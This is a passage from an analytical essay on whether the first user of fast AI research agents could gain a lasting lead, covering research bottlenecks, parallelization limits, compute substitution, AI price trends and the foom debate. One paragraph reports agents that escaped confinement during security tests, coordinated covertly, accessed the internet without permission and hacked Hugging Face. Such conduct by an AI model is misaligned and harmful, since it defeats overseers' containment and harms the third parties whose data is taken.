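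The economist Benjamin Jones models research in terms of money instead of time. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and the rate of progress is a kind of average of how much gets done at each task. One enormous value can pull up an ordinary average, but Amdahl's law corresponds to a harmonic mean, in which the smallest values have the most influence.

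Suppose machines take a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. If the harmonic mean is used to combine the output of different tasks, progress goes 2.25 times as fast when the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that still limit progress, and 1.5 times as fast when it keeps its budget unchanged. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the 2.25 falls to 1.44.

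The results change greatly when AI takes over work that people do now. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and all the machines are again infinitely productive, Jones finds at most a fourfold gain. If AI does 90% of those tasks, the limit is 225-fold. He therefore expects enormous gains in fields like pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

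Which average is right is an empirical question, and Jones bases his choice of the harmonic mean on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It estimated the strength of such bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the harmonic mean roughly fits the typical field. The study compared research teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics, his own field, has not sped up nearly as much.

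A laboratory that saves money on thinking can use it to run more experiments in parallel, but not to finish a three-month experiment in an afternoon.

### Trammell on dividing up research

Early users would have many minds as well as fast ones. In July 2026 the economist Phil Trammell published a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, on how much the extra minds would add. He explains the argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Doubling all the inputs to a factory can double its output, because the same work can be done twice, but doubling all the inputs to research may just produce the same discovery twice, which is no more useful than making it once.

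More researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. In economists' standard models, some effort may be wasted, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress. But each further doubling raises the rate by the same proportion, so in these models progress can be as fast as you like with enough researchers.

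Trammell finds this implausible and asks readers to imagine a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

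He calls such aids parallelization technology. The amount of effective research then equals the number of researchers available or the number that the existing technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. His example from AI is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. He thinks the number of available researchers has usually been the smaller of the two, so economists lost little by ignoring the limit set by the technology. Automation could change this very suddenly.

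Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, and its tools and methods could usefully employ up to 40,000. If automating research gives it the equivalent of 20 million researchers, its effective research rises only twentyfold, even though its workforce has grown ten-thousandfold. After that, its effective research grows only as fast as the number of researchers it can usefully employ.

The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling never matters and the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate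 indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Past growth rates can't settle the question, because they come from a period in which the ceiling probably did not matter.

Trammell argues that running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result would not avoid the problem, because there are too many possibilities. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters could take 2^(10 trillion) forms, and storing them all would need a structure too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

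He sees two practical limits. The first is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to shorten any one of them. The second limit is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and choose between directions.

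AI systems may coordinate much better than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records immediately, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have moved faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

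Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, and he lists other ways in which automation could speed up research, such as AI systems developing better judgement about which ideas to try. He wants researchers to measure the ceiling. They could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and record how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time needs to be fixed because the problem also gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and a long experiment would mix that effect with the effect of adding agents. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

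The paper also suggests a less demanding test, checking whether researchers could have found the past improvements to NanoGPT all at once or whether each one made sense only after the one before it. It seems that a company already running thousands of agents could easily do either test.

### What speed can do that copies cannot

A million copies of a mind take as long as one copy to finish a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before, but a mind that thinks ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time. So a fast mind can escape part of Trammell's ceiling. In the robot factory, it would shorten the rounds of finding improvements and designing tests, and it would replace several slower workers who would otherwise have to keep one another informed. It would not shorten the tests themselves, since an experiment with ten thousand steps that must run in order takes just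 as long however fast the mind waiting for it thinks.

Computer scientists define this distinction precisely. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, you can fill in many squares independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so extra people wouldn't help. A large set of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may need the same total amount of computation, but only the easy set goes faster with more processors.

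Formally, they call a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size N, and a number of successive steps that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of N. For a problem with a million parts, that logarithm is about 20 (in base 2), so the number of successive steps might be 20 or 400 instead of a million. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit can solve it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

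One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that each switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. The rule has only eight cases, but as far as anyone knows, finding the state of a cell after a million rounds requires working through the rounds in order. Simulating many colliding particles is hard in the same way, because an arrangement of billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues conjecture that making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. This helps explain why language models do better when they write out their reasoning, since each token adds another sequential step. It also means that the number of tokens they produce per second determines how fast they can follow a long argument.

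It is unclear how much of research is like this. The definition covers the hardest instances of a problem, and Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For example, a simulation may be easy to approximate even if no shortcut gives the exact result.

One fast mind has another advantage over many slower ones. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of language models on search tasks, proves for two of its tasks that splitting a fixed budget of guesses among several independent attempts cannot beat the best strategy for a single attempt with the whole budget, because the single searcher could make the same guesses itself. By the same reasoning, one mind that runs ten times as fast can in principle do the work of ten slower ones by taking their jobs in turn. The ten cannot keep up with the fast mind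 when each job depends on the result of the one before.

Real models do not always search in the best way, and when they don't, several separate attempts can work better than one long one. Suppose that four times the budget only doubles a model's chance of success. If an attempt with a quarter of the budget succeeds 10% of the time, four such attempts find the answer 34% of the time, and one long attempt finds it only 20% of the time. If the short attempt succeeds 48% of the time, the long attempt does slightly better, with a 96% chance of success compared with 93% for four short ones. An early user with a very hard problem might therefore prefer several independent minds to one fast one.

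The cost figures did not settle the choice between a few fast agents and many slow ones, which depends on how much crowding slows research. Crowding is usually modelled by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.4, fifty times as many researchers achieve only as much as a fivefold increase in speed would. The company in question can run either 1.2 million agents or 20,000 agents that are ten times faster. With a power of 0.4, having a sixtieth as many agents divides the pace of its research thinking by about five, but the tenfold speed more than makes up for that, so the thinking goes nearly twice as fast overall. With a power of 0.7, the smaller number divides the pace by almost 18, and the fast agents achieve little more than half as much as the slow ones.

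Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also discusses, gives one reason to expect crowding. Communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form nearly half a million. Agents that share their records automatically may avoid much of this communication.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Digital minds use the same chips as the experiments they run. The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers assumes that they use all of its computing power, which would leave none for testing their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, for running AI systems and for training them as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour.

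How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this by estimating the elasticity of substitution σ between research computing power and human labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If σ is above 1, the two can replace each other fairly well, and more thinking always brings more research. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research can be done, however much thinking is added.

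Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally at the start, and a company gets a thousand times as much thinking from the same chips. Its effective research rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, doubles if σ is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from price changes because they could not experiment on the companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If the companies could easily replace people with chips, they should have bought many more chips per employee in response. The strength of that response gives σ. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and ran the analysis in two ways.

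When chips were measured by plain computing power, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes thinking and chips good substitutes. The other analysis accounted for the growing size of models. A researcher who wants to improve a huge model may have to test ideas on models nearly as large, so the useful measure might be the number of these near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Each experiment became more expensive over the period, even relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

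So the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power in most cases, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second analysis, because the number of near-frontier experiments is research computing power divided by training computing power. A fixed ratio makes that number the same for every company in every year, so its effect is hard to estimate. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and they pieced together some of the wages from job advertisements.

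The first analysis has better data but leaves out something that practitioners consider important. If it were complete, adding model size should not have changed the result, but it changed it enormously. I put little weight on either number. To settle the disagreement, we need to know how well lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. If they carry over well, a fast mind can learn a great deal from tests that use little compute.

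### The slow corporation

Another way to assess premise 3 is to ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Greenblatt and Lifland on the AI Futures Project blog, compares three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

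| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's AI companies | A mixture, as now | The world's 100 best |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated research with 200,000 AI researchers. Each thinks 50 times faster than a person, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp is about as far below NormalCorp as AutomatedCorp is above it.

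Most people expect SlowCorp to get very little done. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks limited computing power would hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why slowing researchers down would reduce output so much more than speeding them up would increase it.

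Slowing researchers down could hurt progress much more than speeding them up would help. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of his wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual amount gains almost nothing, because land and water have to be in balance. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research has such a balance, because the computing power used in it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and is still useful. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could use the same argument to expect little from humans.

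One reader raised a good objection under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Computing power has grown enormously, but models have grown with it, so the number of experiments near full size may not have grown at all. He asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, or models that use tools, by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The reply was that a company with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, giving up some of the benefit of its chips for much faster progress in methods. That seems right to me, but it works only if the smaller model is already capable enough for researchers to learn anything from the experiments.

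Another reader objected that the comparison between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp is not symmetrical. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week, which is too short for a normal large training run. It would flounder mainly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always worked within those limits would have developed faster training runs and automated more of its testing, so it would do much better. AutomatedCorp's researchers, by contrast, have plenty of time to adapt their methods. SlowCorp's failure therefore exaggerates the value of speed. The reader could not imagine the fairer comparison clearly enough to draw any conclusion from it.

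In a third objection, a reader argued that a thousand research groups might produce the same twenty insights fifty times. The reader accepted the model but preferred an estimate of a tenfold gain to one of twentyfold. The reply in defence of the higher figure was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster and better as well as more numerous, so duplication affects only part of their advantage.

The comparison also leaves out the delay that Trammell emphasizes. With 50 years to work, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on a single training run. The real company it stands for would have to finish that run in about five weeks, using fifty times as many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, which is reasonable if training runs can be split efficiently across the extra chips, but misleading otherwise. One reader said he couldn't stop thinking about this problem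 and that it shaped his whole reaction to the example.

Even Greenblatt's guess is far below the increase in thinking. If the fiftyfold speed-up alone produced a twentyfold gain, thinking would make up about 97% of AI research under Amdahl's formula. For a tenfold gain, it would make up about 92%. A twentyfold gain would make a one-week lead worth about four and a half months of ordinary work on better methods. A year-long lead would be worth far more, but probably less than twenty years of AI progress, because some progress comes from adding chips and good ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt thinks a company that achieved a twentyfold gain would very likely make at least three years of overall AI progress in its first year.

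## How long access stays scarce

A company whose research goes twenty times as fast gains on its rivals only while they cannot use equally good minds. Cortese estimated this window at about six years, assuming that access means owning a big enough machine. Access to AI systems is more complicated because it takes several forms, and one may become common while another stays rare.

### Four kinds of access

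A person or company can hold a model's weights, own the computers that run many copies of it, buy access to it from someone else, or buy access at top speed.

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy, retrain and run it without permission, and its maker cannot recall the weights once they are public. But running the model requires chips, and the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once. Customers who buy access to a model get its answers without the weights or the chips, and the seller can change the terms, refuse some kinds of work or close the account. Top speed costs extra, and money may not be enough to get it, since OpenAI has opened its fastest service only to selected customers.

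Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of its best model, and a university runs them on a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its conversations. At half a million tokens per researcher-day, the university gets about 1,700 researcher-days of work every day, which would transform most universities. If the laboratory has as much computing power as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, it could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. It would then still have about 12,000 times as much research labour as the university, even after publishing the weights.

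Use of a model can also spread widely while its weights do not, as when a laboratory keeps the weights secret and sells the model to millions of customers. Access may be narrow even inside the company that owns the model. A firm might employ thousands of people, for instance, but let only a handful direct its strongest model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats concentration within a leading AI project separately from concentration between projects.

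Premise 2 can therefore be true for one kind of access and false for another. Most of the measurements are of the price of using a model at ordinary speed.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), it took a past model's score, found the cheapest model at each later date that matched or beat that score, and fitted a steady percentage decline to the prices. Matching GPT-4's score on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 by December 2024. Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

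*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) found that prices fell only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It measured the price of running a whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so they can be cheap per token and still expensive to use. Epoch AI left them out of its figures because a price per token would have been misleading.

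Gundlach and colleagues give two more reasons for their lower estimate. Their data start in April 2024 and so miss any sudden drop when the market was new, and they fitted almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The number of models probably affects the estimated trend a good deal. Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices. In the GPT-4 example, the first and last prices alone imply a 27-fold fall each year, while the fitted line gives a 40-fold fall.

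The point about the early market is harder to accept, because Epoch AI's median yearly price drop rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it excluded data from before January 2024. Prices may have fallen more slowly after February 2025, the date of the newest model in Epoch AI's data. Counting tokens doesn't explain the whole gap either, because Epoch AI found that the cost of running entire tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the largest mismatch, the test's cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price fell 400-fold.

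The MIT estimate is the safer guide for the systems that now do research, which reason at length, but it averages over very different cases. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, and only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. The first digital minds would belong in the top group, so their price might fall faster than the average. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on software engineering to rule out the possibility that prices there did not fall at all.

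A third measure gives much slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models by market tier and finds that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices show almost no trend, and time explains about 3% of their variation. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much on average as the others.

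These declines look slow because they compare prices at the same place in the market, where the models keep improving. This year's economy model is much better than last year's. A buyer who wants last year's best mind can wait for it to get cheap, but matching the leader means paying the flagship price every year.

### From a price to a window

Suppose the first fast digital mind costs $1 million a day to use, and count access as scarce until the price reaches $100 a day, which is less than a skilled person's wage in a rich country. The price then has to fall 10,000-fold. If it falls by a factor of f each year, the window in years is

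window = ln(10,000)/ln(f)

The table gives the result for several rates, along with the subjective time one mind would have at speed-up factors of 6 and 50, roughly the range of today's language models.

| Yearly fall in price | What the rate measures | Window | Subjective years at a factor of 6 | Subjective years at a factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | Price per token, data since January 2024 | 1.7 years | 10 | 87 |
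| 50-fold | Price per token, median of all trends | 2.4 years | 14 | 118 |
| 10-fold | Price of a whole test, high estimate | 4.0 years | 24 | 200 |
| 5-fold | Price of a whole test, low estimate | 5.7 years | 34 | 286 |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 8.4 years | 50 | 419 |

The last rate also comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They looked only at open-weight models, because different companies can sell access to the same model, and this competition keeps prices close to cost. They then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The 3-fold rate would apply if chips stopped getting cheaper and sellers had no profit margins left to cut.

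Subjective years overstate what the early user gains, because faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. If a tenth of ordinary research time is spent waiting for experiments, four years of access to minds running 50 times faster than humans yields 34 years of ordinary progress rather than 200, which is still a large gain.

How long access stays scarce depends less on the starting price than on how fast the price falls. If it falls 10-fold a year, a mind that costs ten times as much at first stays scarce for only one more year. Today's fast agents would start at a much lower price. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens a second produces 86.4 million tokens a day. OpenAI charges $100 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra's fast service, so the agent would cost $8,640 a day at that price, although the service does not run at that speed. If the price fell 10-fold a year, it would reach $100 a day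 in just under two years.

The calculation estimates when ordinary buyers would get access, but the early user's strongest rivals would be large AI companies and governments, which could pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, from the first day. They would go without only if the owner refused to sell or there were too few chips to serve them. Cortese's six years are therefore a poor guide to how long rival laboratories would lack access, which matters most in a race between them.

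None of these price trends covers speed, either. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model so that differences in speed would not distort the trend, and Epoch AI lists output speed among the features its benchmarks leave out. Top speed may stay expensive long after ordinary use becomes cheap. The only sign to the contrary is the drop in Anthropic's fast-mode price, but a price cut by one company is weak evidence of a trend.

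### The cost of thinking hard

Developers can improve a model's answers by training it for longer or by letting it do more computing while somebody is using it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the first top systems could rely so heavily on the second method that they would start out expensive to use. If an AI system matches an expert only by reasoning for an enormous number of tokens about each problem, even its owner cannot run it cheaply, and a given stock of chips supports few copies.

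Gundlach and colleagues cite Ord on OpenAI's breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where running the model reportedly cost $3,000. In their own data, the price of reaching any given score fell quickly, but the cost of running the newest models on a benchmark stayed flat or rose because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, now costs thousands of dollars for some models.

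If Ord is right, weights are worth much less to anyone who lacks computers. Suppose each expert-level copy uses $1 million of computing a day. A thief with the weights and $10 million a day to spend can run ten copies, while a laboratory with a hundred times the computing power can run a thousand. The laboratory's access is therefore scarcer, but it is also less valuable, because the laboratory hoped for millions of automated researchers.

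This kind of scarcity may not last, because newer models also need less reasoning to reach the same answer. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of work by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting got the same score with 5 million, nearly a ninefold reduction in eight months. However, the newer model may cost more per token, and this is a second-hand account of a single test. If token use keeps falling at a similar rate, heavy computing at run time would lengthen the window mainly by raising the starting price. A tenfold higher price would then add about a year, as before.

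### How capabilities reach other people

If a model's owner refuses to sell it, others may still get equivalent capabilities. Competitors can develop a similar model independently, companies can publish their models' weights, and rivals can train on one another's outputs, hire one another's staff, or steal from one another.

Rivals can develop a system without the leader's help, but even a small hint speeds them up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the example of o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI kept the model's weights private but published a graph showing that its performance rose with the amount of computing it used at run time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

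Open-weight release gives the most access, since anyone with enough chips can then run and alter the model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Gundlach and colleagues, using an older estimate, also put the lag at a few months. By this measure, access to weights stays scarce for a far shorter time than any window in the table.

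The leader's real window is probably longer than four months. The comparison covers released models, and the leading companies use their newest systems internally first. If a company uses a model privately for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after its release is seven months behind. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it on the test questions, deliberately or not. And the lag stays short only while some company near the frontier is willing to publish its models' weights.

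A company needs only a customer's access to a rival's model to distill it, so distillation works on any model whose owner sells access but not on one kept private. The company sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A billion tokens of answers at $50 per million would cost $50,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. The seller can make this harder by limiting accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, but heavy legitimate use looks much like distillation.

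Staff who change jobs take methods with them, including the knowledge of which experiments failed. They usually do not take the weights.

Spies may steal a model's weights or the research behind it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI research, calls for urgency on this point and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. That claim is unproven, and a spy who can read a company's messages cannot necessarily steal its weights. But a thief who does reach the weights could copy a ten-terabyte file in about 22 hours over a connection that carries a gigabit a second. The thief would then have the finished model without repeating the research, but would still have to find the chips to run it.

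### Leaks when progress is ten times faster

All these delays come from a period when people did most of the research. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considered how such delays would change in a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because the people, their institutions and the internet would be much the same. He also argued that companies would not face 10 to 100 times as much pressure to sell their inventions, noting that DeepMind had never made a profit and its parent company kept paying for it.

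Suppose a new method takes four months to leak to a rival. At today's pace, the method is four months out of date when the rival gets it. If the leader is moving ten times as fast and the leak still takes four months, the method is out of date by 40 months of today's progress, so the same number of leaks is worth much less to the rival.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had spies inside it and still took four more years to build a bomb. The comparison works well for stolen ideas but poorly for stolen weights, because Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium before they could use a bomb design, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto enough chips.

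Secrets might also leak more slowly from a firm run by AI, even as they became more valuable. Once AI systems do the research, hardly any humans need to know the details, so rivals have few experts to hire and foreign agencies have few insiders to recruit. The firm can monitor its AI systems far more closely than it could monitor thousands of employees. If those systems also lead in computer security, break-ins become harder.

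The argument is convincing about staff changing jobs and human spies, but those may not be the main ways the technology spreads. Sales and publications seem to have spread more AI technology than espionage has, and a firm with very capable AI would give up a lot of money if it sold nothing. Putting all the expertise into one set of model weights also makes a single theft more damaging, because the thief gets the AI that does the research as well as the results.

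AI workers can also break out of confinement. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Agents capable of this could presumably also leak their owner's secrets.

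In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a different flaw in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time. Suppose a rival lacks 120 of the leader's ideas and discovers 30 a month, which puts it four months behind. If its research becomes ten times as fast, it finds the same 120 ideas in 12 days. So the access window shrinks when everyone speeds up, even if nothing leaks. In the discussion below the review, he still expects leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology does, but he is unsure whether this would offset the shrinkage.

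If progress ran at ten times today's pace, rivals could still keep up by using machines to copy the leader, but methods of copying that depend on people would be too slow. A rival with good AI of its own could rediscover methods, train on purchased answers and reverse-engineer the leader's products at close to the leader's speed. A rival with only human researchers would copy at today's speed while the leader moved ten times as fast. Someone who changed jobs after three months' notice would bring ideas as outdated as 30-month-old ideas are today.

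Stealing weights would still work, since copying them takes hours, but a thief who needed three months to prepare a break-in would have few chances before the leader moved further ahead. Open-weight releases would speed up only partly, because a developer that starts training after seeing the leader's result has to wait for its own training run, unless it can improve a model it already has. Chan and colleagues say a training run can take three months or more.

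The leader can keep rivals from distilling its models or studying its products by selling nothing, but it gives up the revenue. It cannot stop a rival with strong AI and plenty of chips from making the same discoveries. Its exclusive access might last weeks against such a rival, but could last years against one whose AI is too weak to do research.

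## Whether the first user's lead widens

According to premise 4, the leader pulls further ahead even of rivals who can repeat its discoveries, because each improvement gives it better researchers to make the next one. People debated this question about uploads years before language models could do research. Both sides accepted that better minds help build better minds, but disagreed about who would benefit.

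### One team or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008 on whether an AI could "foom", or improve itself very quickly. In one post, *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson considers a world with uploads and no other machine intelligence. He expects dozens of groups to try to make an upload as soon as a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He expects most to fail and the others to learn from their mistakes. Hanson can't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could copy a successful method without starting again. He doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

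The leader would then try to make its upload cheaper. Hanson expects the first few tenfold cost reductions to come easily and the rest slowly, from many small improvements. Once an upload costs much less than the wages of some profession, the leader would start selling. Sales would make leaks more likely, but he thinks the leader would find the revenue irresistible.

Hanson's precedent is Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, as in Good's loop but with people still involved. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced no competitors. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's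 output becomes an input to its own work. On that view, Engelbart failed because a mouse makes a programmer only slightly better at inventing the next tool.

An upload could do the programmer's job itself. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, based his reply to Hanson, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, on this difference. Once a project can run an upload for less than a skilled worker's wage, copying its own engineers becomes cheaper than hiring new ones or working with competitors. The copies can learn unfamiliar fields quickly and then be copied themselves, so the project is limited by its supply of computers rather than experts.

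Shulman describes the feedback with three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent on improving uploads. Its hardware is h, and its efficiency, e, is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at a rate of h × e, and e depends on s. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes the interval a tenth as long, so a doubling that took eight months would take 24 days. If e rises faster than s, the doublings keep getting shorter.

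Shulman cares a great deal about how quickly a project could get more computers. A government could hand over a large share of its country's server farms. A secret project could have fast uploads write music, games and books, sell them through an ordinary website, and use the money to rent hardware.

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake, because using your own product costs you whatever others would have paid for it. Suppose a day of an upload's work costs the leader $10 in computing and sells for $100. If the leader uses that day for research, it gives up $100 in sales, the same amount a rival would pay to hire the upload, so the leader's research is no cheaper than the rival's.

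The argument is right as long as the leader sells to its rivals. If it refuses, and a rival has to pay a human $500 for the same work, research costs the rival five times as much. Shulman thought the leader would have good reason to refuse, because sole knowledge of the method earns it a far higher return on research money than anyone else can get, and selling puts the secret at risk. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only the service. AI companies now do much the same when they sell access to a model and keep the weights private.

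The economist James Miller raised a different objection. If a rival with a worse design can expect to make a profit eventually, investors will lend it whatever it needs, so the leader's income gives it no financial advantage. Shulman agreed, provided that lenders could count on being repaid, but they might not be able to enforce a debt against a firm that had just gone through an intelligence explosion.

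Yudkowsky ended one exchange by remarking that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, but concluded that most such processes may be slow, so anyone who expects a fast one has to explain why.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defends a view close to Hanson's in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book. He argues that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology makes up for its size. Such a group usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace agrees that hoarding is often a mistake, and notes that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking power.

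A fast mind that can do research is valuable to its owner even if no one else uses it, whereas writing is useless to someone with nobody to write to. That makes hoarding a fast mind more reasonable than hoarding writing.

### How long the takeoff lasts

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the usual gap between rival projects. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. In a 30-year takeoff, a project one year behind makes almost the whole climb alongside the leader, but in a one-week takeoff, the leader finishes before that project has begun.

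A takeoff of a year or two is harder to judge because both projects are improving at the same time. Bostrom argues that the leader may still end up far ahead if progress accelerates, since the leader will be improving rapidly while the follower is still in the slow early stage.

Readers of Grace's guide also discussed whether watching the leader closely would help a rival keep up. Bostrom thinks the rival might still need months to change its approach. One reader objected that a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, and that the rival might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing. Such delays could take up most of a short takeoff, though they would hardly matter in one that lasted several years.

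### The feedback as an equation

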